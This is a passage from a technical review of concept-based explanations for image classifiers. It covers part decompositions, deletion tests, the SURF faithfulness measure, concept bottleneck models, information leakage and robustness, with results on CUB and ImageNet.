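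2. Each part gets a scale αᵢ, chosen so that α₁p₁ + … + αₖpₖ comes as close as possible to the class's weights v.
3. The remainder R = v − (α₁p₁ + … + αₖpₖ) is divided into r₁ + … + rₖ, and each share is added to its part.

The final parts p̃ᵢ = αᵢpᵢ + rᵢ add up to v. Each part has its own heatmap, and the averages of these heatmaps add up to the logit. Unlike ProtoPNet, which keeps only a prototype's best match, this design averages over every location in the heatmap.

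The third step could ruin the parts. In the simplest version, each part takes a share of R in proportion to its scale, which may pull it towards meaningless features. Tan and colleagues instead search for shares whose heatmaps resemble those of the original parts. They minimise

Σᵢ ‖Norm(F·pᵢ) − Norm(F·rᵢ)‖², subject to r₁ + … + rₖ = R,

where F contains the features of the class's images and Norm puts the heatmaps on a common scale. With three parts in a ResNet-34, the search has to set 1,024 numbers, but it stops after at most 100 steps. The shares it finds may therefore be far from the best ones.

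### Results on CUB and ImageNet

Tan and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CUB and split each species' weights into three parts. They compared the results with six part-based models, including ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and TesNet, using Huang and colleagues' consistency and stability scores. In each cell, the first number is the best score among the six models and the second is Tan and colleagues' score.

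| Convolutional layers | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 53.3, 62.3 | 66.3, 79.5 | 82.8%, 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.7, 60.0 | 65.7, 76.0 | 83.8%, 86.2% |
| VGG-19 | 46.8, 49.7 | 62.7, 56.9 | 81.4%, 81.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.1, 65.2 | 66.1, 82.8 | 84.8%, 84.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 62.2, 60.0 | 67.5, 80.7 | 84.7%, 85.9% |

Tan and colleagues' parts do well on consistency and very well on stability, considering that the networks had no special training. But the comparison includes only the base version of Huang and colleagues' model. With ResNet-34, the full version beat the parts on consistency and accuracy, though not on stability.

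The advantage is clearer on ImageNet, where retraining a part-based model takes a lot of computing resources. A pretrained ResNet-34 kept its accuracy of 75.1%. With the same convolutional layers, ProtoPNet reached 65.5% and Deformable ProtoPNet reached 63.4%. ProtoPool and TesNet ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

The unchanged accuracy is no evidence for the parts, however, because any vectors that add up to v would preserve it. A more informative experiment left out the remainder:

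| Parts per class | ResNet-34 | ViT-Base | CoC-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, without the remainder | 16.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| 5, without the remainder | 20.4% | 52.1% | 49.3% |
| 10, without the remainder | 28.4% | 54.8% | 54.3% |
| Any of these, with the remainder | 75.1% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

ViT-Base is a vision transformer, and CoC-Tiny treats an image as a set of points. In the ResNet-34, the three parts that NMF found give an accuracy of only 16.4%. Most of the information that separates the classes is in the remainder.

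### What a part means after absorbing the remainder

The oriole example shows how this can happen. Its scaled parts add up to (2, 2, 2), and the remainder is (1, −2, 1). At every location of the oriole photograph, the remainder contributes exactly zero, because NMF chose parts that rebuild that photograph's features. The head part contributes 3.25 to the logit and the belly part 4.25, however the remainder is divided between them. (ICE's figures for the same photograph were 3 and 4.5. Both pairs add up to 7.5, so an exact total does not even settle how much each part contributes.)

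Now take a bird of another species with average features of (0.5, 2, 0.5). The network gives it a "Scott's oriole" logit of 3, but the explanation depends on who gets the remainder:

| Division of the remainder | "Head" contributes | "Belly" contributes | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Equal shares | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| All to the head part | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All to the belly part | 3 | 0 | 3 |

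The surrogate doubles the score of the wrong species if the remainder is left out. Including the remainder corrects the score, but depending on the explanation, the reader may learn that the bird's head or its belly looks nothing like an oriole's. The last three explanations are equally exact but give different reasons, and their heatmaps on the oriole photograph are identical.

Real features do not fit the parts so neatly, and Tan and colleagues' constraint does help. It gave much better consistency and stability than dividing the remainder in proportion, and with five or ten parts it even improved on the original NMF parts. But the constraint compares heatmaps only on images of the class itself, and the consistency score uses only images of the prototype's own species, so neither checks what a part responds to in other species, where the remainder may matter most. A useful test would be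 to edit the head in photographs of similar species and see whether only the head part's contribution changes.

Tan and colleagues also describe a misclassified photograph of an oboe. When they set the contribution of a part shaped like a long thin pipe to zero, the network classified the photograph correctly. This is a convenient way to correct an error, but it is weak evidence about the part's meaning, because removing any large positive contribution to the wrong class's score lowers that score.

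### What deletion tests measure

Many researchers test concepts by deleting them. If the explanation ranks the concepts correctly, removing the top ones should damage the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues covered the segments belonging to ACE's five most important concepts, and the network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had got right. Keeping only the top five concepts preserved about 80% of the original accuracy. Fel and colleagues instead deleted concepts from the features, by setting a concept's strength to zero and rebuilding the feature vector. In tests on more than 100,000 images, the output fell faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score.

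Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Painting it grey or setting it to zero may leave traces of it or damage neighbouring concepts. Deletion also creates unrealistic inputs, as LIME's masking does. Changing the features instead of the pixels doesn't remove the problem if non-linear layers follow. If only a linear head follows, the change in the logit is predictable, but then the test only subtracts the contribution already given in the explanation.

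Vielhaben and colleagues make the altered images more realistic by filling each gap with content extended from its surroundings. They also point out that the steepest possible drop comes from a single concept covering the whole object, which would get an excellent score but explain no more than a heatmap. They therefore look for a drop that continues over several concepts, and on this test MCD did better than ACE and a variant of MCD that uses k-means.

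Deletion tests are still used. *ConEx* (2026), which finds concepts with the help of vision-language models, compares its method with ACE, ICE and MCD using concept insertion and deletion.

### A surrogate simple enough to follow

Kumar and Ahuja propose measuring the surrogate directly. Earlier work also did this, but its surrogates were much more complicated than the explanation shown to the reader. ICE's evaluation rebuilds the full feature vector and passes it through the original head, and ConceptSHAP's needs a trained network of about a million weights. Neither evaluation uses the displayed importance scores, so those scores could be completely wrong without affecting the result.

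Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), does only what a reader could do with the explanation. It multiplies the strength cᵢₖ of each concept k by its stated importance αᵢₖ and adds up the products to predict the logit of class i:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ·cᵢₖ

SURF then compares these predictions with the network's outputs for all C classes on N images, once as logits y and once as probabilities p:

logit error = (1/(N·C)) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

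probability error = (1/(2N)) Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

Both sums run over all images and classes. The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move between classes for the two outputs to match, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives three species 60%, 30% and 10%, and the surrogate gives them 90%, 5% and 5%, the error is (0.3 + 0.25 + 0.05)/2, or 0.3. SURF reports both errors because logits have no common scale across networks, and mistakes among unlikely classes barely change the probabilities.

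To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The perfect one was the head's own weights. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the directions too. The table shows how often the surrogate's top label matched the network's, followed by the probability error, for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101.

| Explanation | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | SURF |
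|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0 |
| Random importances | 100%, 0 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random directions and importances | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate did not detect the random importances at all, and ConceptSHAP's scored the completely random explanation best. Only SURF's errors rose at each step. SURF's surrogate has the same form as the head, which guarantees its perfect score in the first row, so the second row is the meaningful test.

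That row also shows that a surrogate can predict the same label as the network with a very different probability. For example, if a network gives one of 101 classes a logit of 8 and the others 0, the top class has a probability of 97%. If the surrogate gives that class a logit of 1 and the others 0, the probability falls to 3%, so the probability error is 0.94 even though the labels match. Random importances between 0 and 1 shrink the logits similarly, and the correct class usually still has the highest one.

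### How faithful are the discovered concepts?

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. CDISCO, the only one not yet described, finds directions by singular value decomposition and ranks them using gradients. Rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ordering of all the classes matches the network's. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For reference, the last row repeats the completely random explanation, which had one direction per class.

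| Method | Same top label | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |
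| Random explanation | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 | 0.00 |

ICE matches the network's label on 98.9% of images, but its probability error is 0.628 and its logit error is no lower than that of random directions. Its order of the classes is almost unrelated to the network's, so a lack of confidence doesn't fully explain these errors. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaces about a fifth of the probability on average.

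Most of these methods learn each class's concepts from images of that class alone. The oriole's parts fit an oriole photograph well, so the oriole class usually gets the highest score. But the surrogate calculates the other classes' logits from parts that were never fitted to orioles, and it gets those logits wrong. In the worked example, it gave the other species a score of 6 where the network gave 3. Explaining why the network preferred one species to a similar one requires both scores to be right.

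MCD and HU-MCD lose their exact total in this test because Kumar and Ahuja set the remainder to zero. This seems fair, since SURF counts only what a reader can interpret and the remainder has no readable meaning. Kumar and Ahuja's treatment of importance scores is more debatable. They took MCD's importances from the head's weights, which have the right units for predicting a logit. CRAFT's importances, however, are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance that Fel and colleagues did not intend as multipliers. CRAFT's poor result therefore shows that its displayed numbers don't combine into a prediction, but not necessarily that it found the wrong parts.

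The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error with two other networks, at 0.226 for Inception-V3 and 0.567 for VGG-11. With VGG-11, it matched the top label on only 62.4% of images even though its logit error was just 0.47, so small errors in the logits can still change the prediction. With a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the autoencoder's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average.

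*FACE* (2025) tries to correct the mismatch while searching for the parts. It adds a term to NMF that rewards agreement between predictions made from the concepts and the network's own predictions. The paper's rationale is that many factorisations are possible, and the features alone do not determine which one reflects the network's reasoning.

### More concepts and earlier layers

Adding concepts makes the explanation longer, and Kumar and Ahuja found that it reliably reduced errors only for MCD and HU-MCD, whose errors fell steadily and then levelled off. The point where they level off is a sensible number of concepts to use, whereas ICE, CRAFT and ACE have usually used an arbitrary number between 10 and 25. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved little or got worse on at least one of the two errors. HU-MCD beat MCD only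 when both used few concepts, a limit that the deletion test in the HU-MCD paper had not shown.

SURF error does not measure whether the concepts are interpretable. Tan and colleagues' parts would have an error of zero, but so does the "perfect" explanation in the sanity check, which consists only of each class's unexplained weight vector. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend using SURF alongside a separate test of interpretability.

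SURF also covers only the final linear layer, so even a perfect account of that layer leaves the convolutional layers unexplained. Concepts in earlier layers pass through non-linear steps before they reach the output, so a weighted sum cannot represent how the network uses them. *FaCT* (2025) addresses this with a new model that traces every logit to concepts from a sparse autoencoder and every concept to the input image. *FaCT* acknowledges that tracing concepts faithfully does not guarantee that a person can interpret them.

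## Do named concepts carry the prediction?

CRAFT, MCD and similar methods find recurring directions in a network's features, and people then have to work out what each direction means. The designers of a concept bottleneck model instead name the concepts first, listing properties such as "black head" and "yellow belly", and train the model to score each property before predicting a label. A score may still respond to something other than the property it is named after, and the prediction may depend on more than the scores.

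### From concept scores to a species

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) converts an ordinary network by resizing one layer to hold exactly one number per concept. An extra loss pushes each number towards the label for its concept. The prediction is f(g(x)), where g computes the concept scores from the image x, and f computes the class from those scores alone. For CUB, g was an Inception-v3 network with 112 concept scores, and f was a single layer of weights. Concept labels are needed for training but not for classifying a new photograph.

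The design promises inspection and correction. A reader can see which scores led to a label, and a person who notices a wrong score can replace it and let the model recalculate. Suppose two species have black heads, but Scott's oriole has a yellow belly and the other species a white one. An invented model might compute

oriole = 3·head + 4·belly and other = 3·head + 4·(1 − belly).

In a photograph with the belly in shadow, the model scores the head at 0.9 and the yellow belly at 0.3, so it predicts the other species, by 5.5 to 3.9. If a birdwatcher who can make out the yellow sets the belly score to 1, the prediction changes to the oriole, by 6.7 to 2.7. The same correction might have no effect if the image could also influence the label without going through these scores.

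Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that g predicts. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

L = L_species + λ·(L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₁₂),

where each numbered term is the loss for one concept. A small λ lets the species labels reshape the concept scores. The results for CUB were as follows.

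| Training | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The ordinary network has no concept scores, so the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the concepts from its features. These classifiers made almost three times as many concept errors as the bottlenecks, which suggests that a network trained only on species does not represent all the concepts in a form that is easy to extract. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

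High concept accuracy on CUB is limited evidence that a model detects the named features. The processed labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so a model that recognises the species can get every concept right without using the beak or the belly. These labels match the per-image ones only about 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a score near 97% therefore requires predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

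### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

Most datasets have no concept labels. Post-hoc bottlenecks address this by keeping a trained network's feature layers fixed, learning one direction in feature space for each concept, and training a new classifier on the resulting scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of concept labels. The original post-hoc model, PCBM, can learn its concepts from a separate labelled collection of images, such as Broden. Label-free bottlenecks get labels from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches text such as "yellow belly". A variant called VLG-CBM uses an object detector to check whether each named concept is present.

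These models replace the base network's classification head with one trained on the true labels, so they aren't trained to reproduce the network's mistakes. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, researchers judge them mainly by accuracy, which is a poor measure of fidelity. In one comparison on CUB, PCBM reached 76% accuracy and its base network, a ResNet-101, reached 88%. With those accuracies, the two could agree on anywhere from 64% to 88% of the images.

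That comparison comes from Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*. Their own method, called "route, interpret, repeat", tries to imitate the network with several small models, or experts:

1. A selector uses an image's concept scores to decide whether an expert should handle it.
2. The expert learns to match the network's outputs on the selected images and expresses its decisions as logical rules.
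3. A new head on the same fixed features learns the residual, the difference between the network's output and the expert's.
4. The process repeats on the remaining images, with the residual model in place of the network.

Different experts can use different concepts to identify the same species. For the bay-breasted warbler, one relied on grey legs and another on a solid belly pattern. With the ResNet-101, six experts covered 90% of the CUB test images and labelled 86% of these correctly. With the final residual model handling the rest, overall accuracy was 84%.

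The training rewards agreement with the network, but the main tests measured accuracy, how much accuracy remained when only a few concepts were used, and the effect of setting important concepts to zero. Two classifiers with accuracies of 84% and 88% could agree on anywhere from 72% to 96% of images. Setting concepts to zero shows that the experts depend on them, but it doesn't show that the base network does.

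An experiment on a network with a known flaw is more informative about the base network. Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to separate waterbirds from landbirds in pictures whose backgrounds usually matched the type of bird. It labelled 96% of waterbirds correctly on water but only 67% on land. For a waterbird it had mistaken for a landbird, the extracted rule included "forest", which is consistent with reliance on the background. They then retrained the network to ignore the background, which brought its experts' accuracy on waterbirds to about 90% in both settings. Background concepts disappeared from the rules, partly because the method drops any concept that it cannot predict with at least 70% accuracy.

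*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a surrogate on the base network's outputs and needs no concept labels. An encoder reduces each image to a few numbers, a decoder rebuilds the image from them, and a small decision tree uses them to predict the network's output. To name each number, a person changes it and looks at what changes in the rebuilt image. The researchers tested SurroCBM on images that each showed three handwritten digits. It scored 96% for a network that identified the first digit, 94% for one that checked whether the last two digits were equal, and 73% for one that added up all three.

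Pan and colleagues present these figures as evidence of high fidelity, but they call the measure "accuracy" and do not make clear whether it compares the surrogate's predictions with the network's or with the true labels. SurroCBM also learns its concepts from the images instead of the network's features. As with Learnable Visual Words, even perfect agreement with the network would not show that the network uses the same concepts.

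*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's outputs mainly to choose concepts. It starts with a large pool of unnamed concepts from a sparse autoencoder and a "teacher", a small neural network trained on the same fixed features. Each round fits the teacher's outputs with the concepts chosen so far and identifies the images with the largest errors. It then finds image regions that the teacher relies on but the current model does not, and adds the concept from those regions that best accounts for the remaining error. One round added a toothed-chain pattern that helped the model recognise chainsaws.

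The final classifier, however, learns from the true labels. During training, AnyBottle randomly drops the concepts chosen last, so that the classifier can work with only the first few. The classifier needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence, and 14 to recognise a polar bear in a harder photograph with 95% confidence. Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher.

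This small gap does not establish high fidelity. AnyBottle was more accurate than its teacher on a dataset of flowers, so the two must disagree on some of those images. When choosing concepts, the method tracks how much of the variation in the teacher's outputs they explain. That is closer to a measure of fidelity, but the main comparison is of accuracy. Stammer and colleagues use an automated system to name the concepts only after selecting them, and have not yet verified the names.

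### Why accuracy does not validate the names

A post-hoc bottleneck can be accurate even if its concept names are meaningless. Suppose a network has two features, a₁ and a₂, and its logit for "Scott's oriole" is 3a₁. Mix the features arbitrarily into

c₁ = 2a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂,

and call the results "curved beak" and "yellow belly". Since c₁ + c₂ = 3a₁, a classifier that simply adds the two scores reproduces the network's logit exactly. The explanation would be "curved beak plus yellow belly", whatever a₁ actually responds to.

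Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if a network's features vary in only m independent directions, m random mixtures of those features are almost always enough to recover them and reproduce the output of a linear head. In practice, the number of independent directions is often far smaller than the number of features. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 kinds of object, accuracy rose with the number of random mixtures, and published post-hoc bottlenecks did only slightly better than the same number of random mixtures.

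The researchers therefore tested the concept scores directly, calling them faithful if they recovered the true concepts on the task's own images. The usual question is instead what the output depends on, and in the two-feature example it depends on both scores even though their names are wrong. The test used artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, divided into 36 classes. The researchers compared each model's trained classifier with a fixed one that applied the correct rules from concepts to classes.

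| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Correct rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Images from the task, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
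| Labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifiers were almost perfect in every row because they learned to decode whatever the concept scores contained. With the correct rules instead of a trained classifier, accuracy fell to 21% for a model that had learned its concepts from very different images. Its concept scores were 98% accurate on those images but only 77% accurate on the task's images, even though "striped" meant the same thing in both.

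This problem can be detected without concept labels for the task by training a simple classifier to tell whether a feature vector comes from the concept images or the task images. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for random guessing and 2 for a perfect classifier. In the experiments, this estimate correlated above 0.9 with the errors in the concept scores.

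Machine-made labels cause trouble when their errors follow a pattern. Random mistakes largely cancel out during training, which is why the model with 25% wrong labels still learned its concepts. But if a labelling model sees a boat whenever there is water, the "boat" score will learn to respond to water. In the researchers' analysis, the errors are harmless if

E[(label − true concept) · feature] = 0

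for every feature, meaning that errors have no systematic relation to the network's features.

The object detector's results show why several measures are needed. Its labels had 85% concept accuracy but gave only 4% accuracy with the correct rules, barely better than guessing. The detector often missed concepts that were present, but concept accuracy can still be high when most concepts are absent. Its errors were also slightly less correlated with the features, on average, than those of CLIP and DINOv3, so it looked like the best of the three by that measure alone. The detector was trained on natural photographs, which are unlike simple shapes on a white background, so its labels may be much better for birds.

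### Leakage and concept embeddings

Even when a bottleneck is trained on correct concept labels, its scores can encode information beyond the named concepts. Suppose Scott's orioles and another species both have yellow bellies, but the model typically gives the orioles a "yellow belly" score of 0.95 and the other species 0.85. A classifier can separate them with a threshold of 0.90. If a person corrects a score of 0.85 to 1 because the belly is clearly yellow, the classifier will mislabel a bird it had identified correctly as a Scott's oriole.

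This is leakage, which means that information about the class reaches the prediction through the concept scores without being part of the concepts' meaning. Formally, the score Ĉ for a concept contains more information about the species Y than the true concept C does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

A concept's score can also leak information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate measures for the two kinds of leakage.

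Concept embedding models can carry more of such information because they represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. The model computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", then mixes them according to the concept's score. The classifier receives the mixed vectors, but the user sees only the scores. Correcting a score switches from one vector to the other, but both can contain details specific to the photograph. Parisini and colleagues describe leakage of class information as part of this design, and also found leakage between concepts.

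### Can the displayed scores account for the prediction?

Common concept models exceed 70% species accuracy on CUB, about twice the 37.5% reached with the per-image attribute labels alone. Saralajew and colleagues examined where the additional accuracy comes from.

The researchers first checked whether the predictions bypass the displayed scores. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the scores alone, then repeated this with the scores rounded to yes or no. For the embedding model, they also trained a probe on the internal vectors. The table gives species accuracy for models trained on the shared species-level labels and on the per-image labels.

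| Model and concept labels | Model itself | Scores | Rounded scores | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | not applicable |
| Embedding model, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Joint bottleneck, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | not applicable |
| Embedding model, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With per-image labels, the embedding model was 15 percentage points more accurate than the probe on its scores. The probe on its internal vectors closed this gap, so the vectors contained the information missing from the scores. The ordinary bottleneck computes its label from its scores, so its small gap may only reflect differences in training.

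In a further test, the researchers rounded the embedding model's scores and chose the species whose list of 112 concepts matched them most closely. This species was the model's own label for 79.5% of images, so a reader using this method would mispredict the model's output for about one image in five.

Rounding does not necessarily prevent leakage either. With species-level labels, the rounded scores still gave almost 70% accuracy, because a full set of yes-or-no answers can identify a species even if the model inferred those answers from the species.

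### How much does the surrounding image contribute?

Saralajew and colleagues varied one family of models to find out how class information enters the concept scores. Each concept had its own projection of the feature map, and its score was the best match at any location. They trained most versions only on concept labels, then used a probe to predict the species from the finished scores. They replaced ResNet-50 with BagNets, which limit each feature to a small patch of the image.

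| Convolutional layers | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores contained about as much information about the species as the per-image attribute labels did. Smaller patches also made the concepts harder to recognise, since a wing pattern or a bird's shape may not fit inside them.

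Training the 33-pixel model on species labels as well raised its species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The length of the feature vector can also carry class information. In a separate experiment with a standard bottleneck, longer vectors tended to activate many concepts at once, and removing the effect of length from the concept scores cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

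Comparing ResNet-50 with the BagNets suggests that much of the class information comes from outside small patches, but it does not isolate the effect of patch size. BagNets are generally weaker classifiers, so some of the drop may come from poorer features. The researchers acknowledge that changing the network may change more than the receptive field. They also did not test every combination of settings (a full factorial design), so the figures do not measure each choice's exact contribution.

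### Do the scores respond to the right part of the bird?

Small patches show where each concept score comes from. For the 33-pixel model, Saralajew and colleagues checked whether each concept's best-matching patch was within about 34 pixels of the corresponding body part. They included only concepts that were present, correctly predicted and tied to a visible part.

| Body part | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
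|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

The model trained on species-level labels often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. This shortcut works because the head helps identify the species, which determines every label. Per-image labels weakened the shortcut, but the concept scores then predicted species with only 25% accuracy. Legs and tails remained difficult, perhaps because they are small and often near the edge of the picture.

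The researchers also blurred the body part named in each concept and measured how much the concept's score fell. In the 33-pixel model, the average drop was 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than when they blurred a random area. But the drop averaged 0.755 for head concepts and only 0.135 for concepts about other parts, which again suggests that the model uses the head as a substitute for those parts.

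The embedding model's scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than with a random blur, yet its species label changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone watching the scores would see almost no reason for the change. Saralajew and colleagues cite similar results for label-free bottlenecks from a 2025 study by Jeon and colleagues, in which concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

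The audit covers only CUB. A model can legitimately exceed the 37.5% reference because the attribute labels are noisy and leave out detail. The embedding model used different convolutional layers and image cropping from the BagNet models, so the sizes of their score drops can't be compared directly. The researchers did not test corrections, but a person who corrects the "yellow belly" score after looking at the belly may be changing a number that the model uses as evidence about the head.

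### Is leakage always harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost never complete. A model that must recognise reptiles will struggle if "scales" is not on its list. Restricting it to the listed concepts makes it less accurate and does not supply the missing one.

He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concept list leaves out, and if the part of the model that represents a listed concept stays separate, so that a person can correct it without destroying the rest. To promote this, he replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values during training and adds a loss that penalises the model if it still gets the class wrong. This encourages the classifier to use the corrected values and to rely on other information only for what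 they lack.

He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck reached 47.6% species accuracy. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost equally well. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, but without the extra loss, corrections had almost no effect on some leaky models, including a hybrid of this kind. Leakage therefore does not always interfere with corrections.

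Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each species' five largest weights in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the strict model. He concludes that if the strict model counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too.

This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts in a similar way, but weaker evidence that they account for its predictions. Five hundred small weights can outweigh five large ones, and the hybrid's extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come largely from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the hybrid's explanations are partial, but replies that no model can explain itself fully with an incomplete list of concepts. That reply does not account for the fact that the strict bottleneck computes its label from the displayed scores, so a reader can reconstruct its prediction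 even when it is wrong. With the hybrid, the reader would also need the 500 unnamed numbers.

The hybrid may still be better for users who mainly want accurate predictions that respond to corrections. But users who want to know why the model chose a species should at least see how much of the score came from unnamed information. Saralajew and colleagues also accept that some leakage can be useful, though they want researchers to identify its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

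### What happens when the image is damaged?

Concept scores can also become unreliable when image quality is poor. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on images with ten kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and missing pixels. All three models used fixed features from a CLIP vision transformer, so the results may not apply to convolutional networks. DCBM builds its concepts from clusters of image segments, while the other two derive theirs from text. The table gives accuracy on clean images and at medium damage, with an ordinary linear classifier on the same features for comparison.

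| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged | CUB, clean | CUB, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| PCBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Linear classifier, no concepts | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |

On ImageNet, the bottlenecks lost about as much accuracy as the linear classifier. But on CUB, they lost 27 to 41 percentage points while the linear classifier lost 22, so the concept layer seems to make fine distinctions between birds more fragile.

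The explanations changed even more than the features. At the highest level of damage, the feature vectors still pointed in broadly the same direction as the originals, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.7. But the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images and 89% to 100% of CUB images, depending on the model.

DCBM is especially sensitive because its 2,048 concept scores are nearly equal, and it rescales them before classification, which magnifies the small differences between them. In one photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. After rescaling, this became a drop from 4.4 to 1.6, and the label changed to "American egret".

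An explanation that changes when the image is damaged can still be faithful. If the damage changed the concept scores and the new scores changed the label, the explanation correctly describes part of what happened. The danger is that this explanation looks as normal as one for a clear photograph. Zhang and colleagues say they measured stability, not faithfulness.

As a partial remedy, they measured how far each concept's score moved when they damaged the training images, removed the least stable concepts and retrained the classifier on clean images. At medium damage, this raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.6 points. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped.

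## How much accuracy does interpretability cost?

Researchers usually judge models that classify images using parts or concepts by how much less accurate they are than an ordinary network. Reported differences range from losses of more than 20 percentage points to small gains. Some of this variation is real, but much of it comes from what researchers choose to compare.

### Rudin's argument, applied to images

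Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some inputs. If a simple model reproduced everything the original computes, nobody would need the original. If an explanation model agrees with the original on 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Users who don't know whether a given explanation is correct cannot rely on it or on the model it explains.

This argument works against a surrogate meant to stand in for a whole network, but it is weaker against narrower explanations. The statement "Hiding the head lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.20" can be exactly right even though it describes only part of the network's behavior. Tan and colleagues' rewriting of the classification head matches the network on every image, but it still needs the convolutional layers, so it doesn't make the network redundant.

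The 90% example also leaves out a simple check. Anyone with both models can run them on the same photograph and discard the explanation if the labels differ. Cases where the labels match but the reasons may differ, as with COMPAS, are harder.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful features, such as age and number of past offences. Three if–then rules predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, whereas interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

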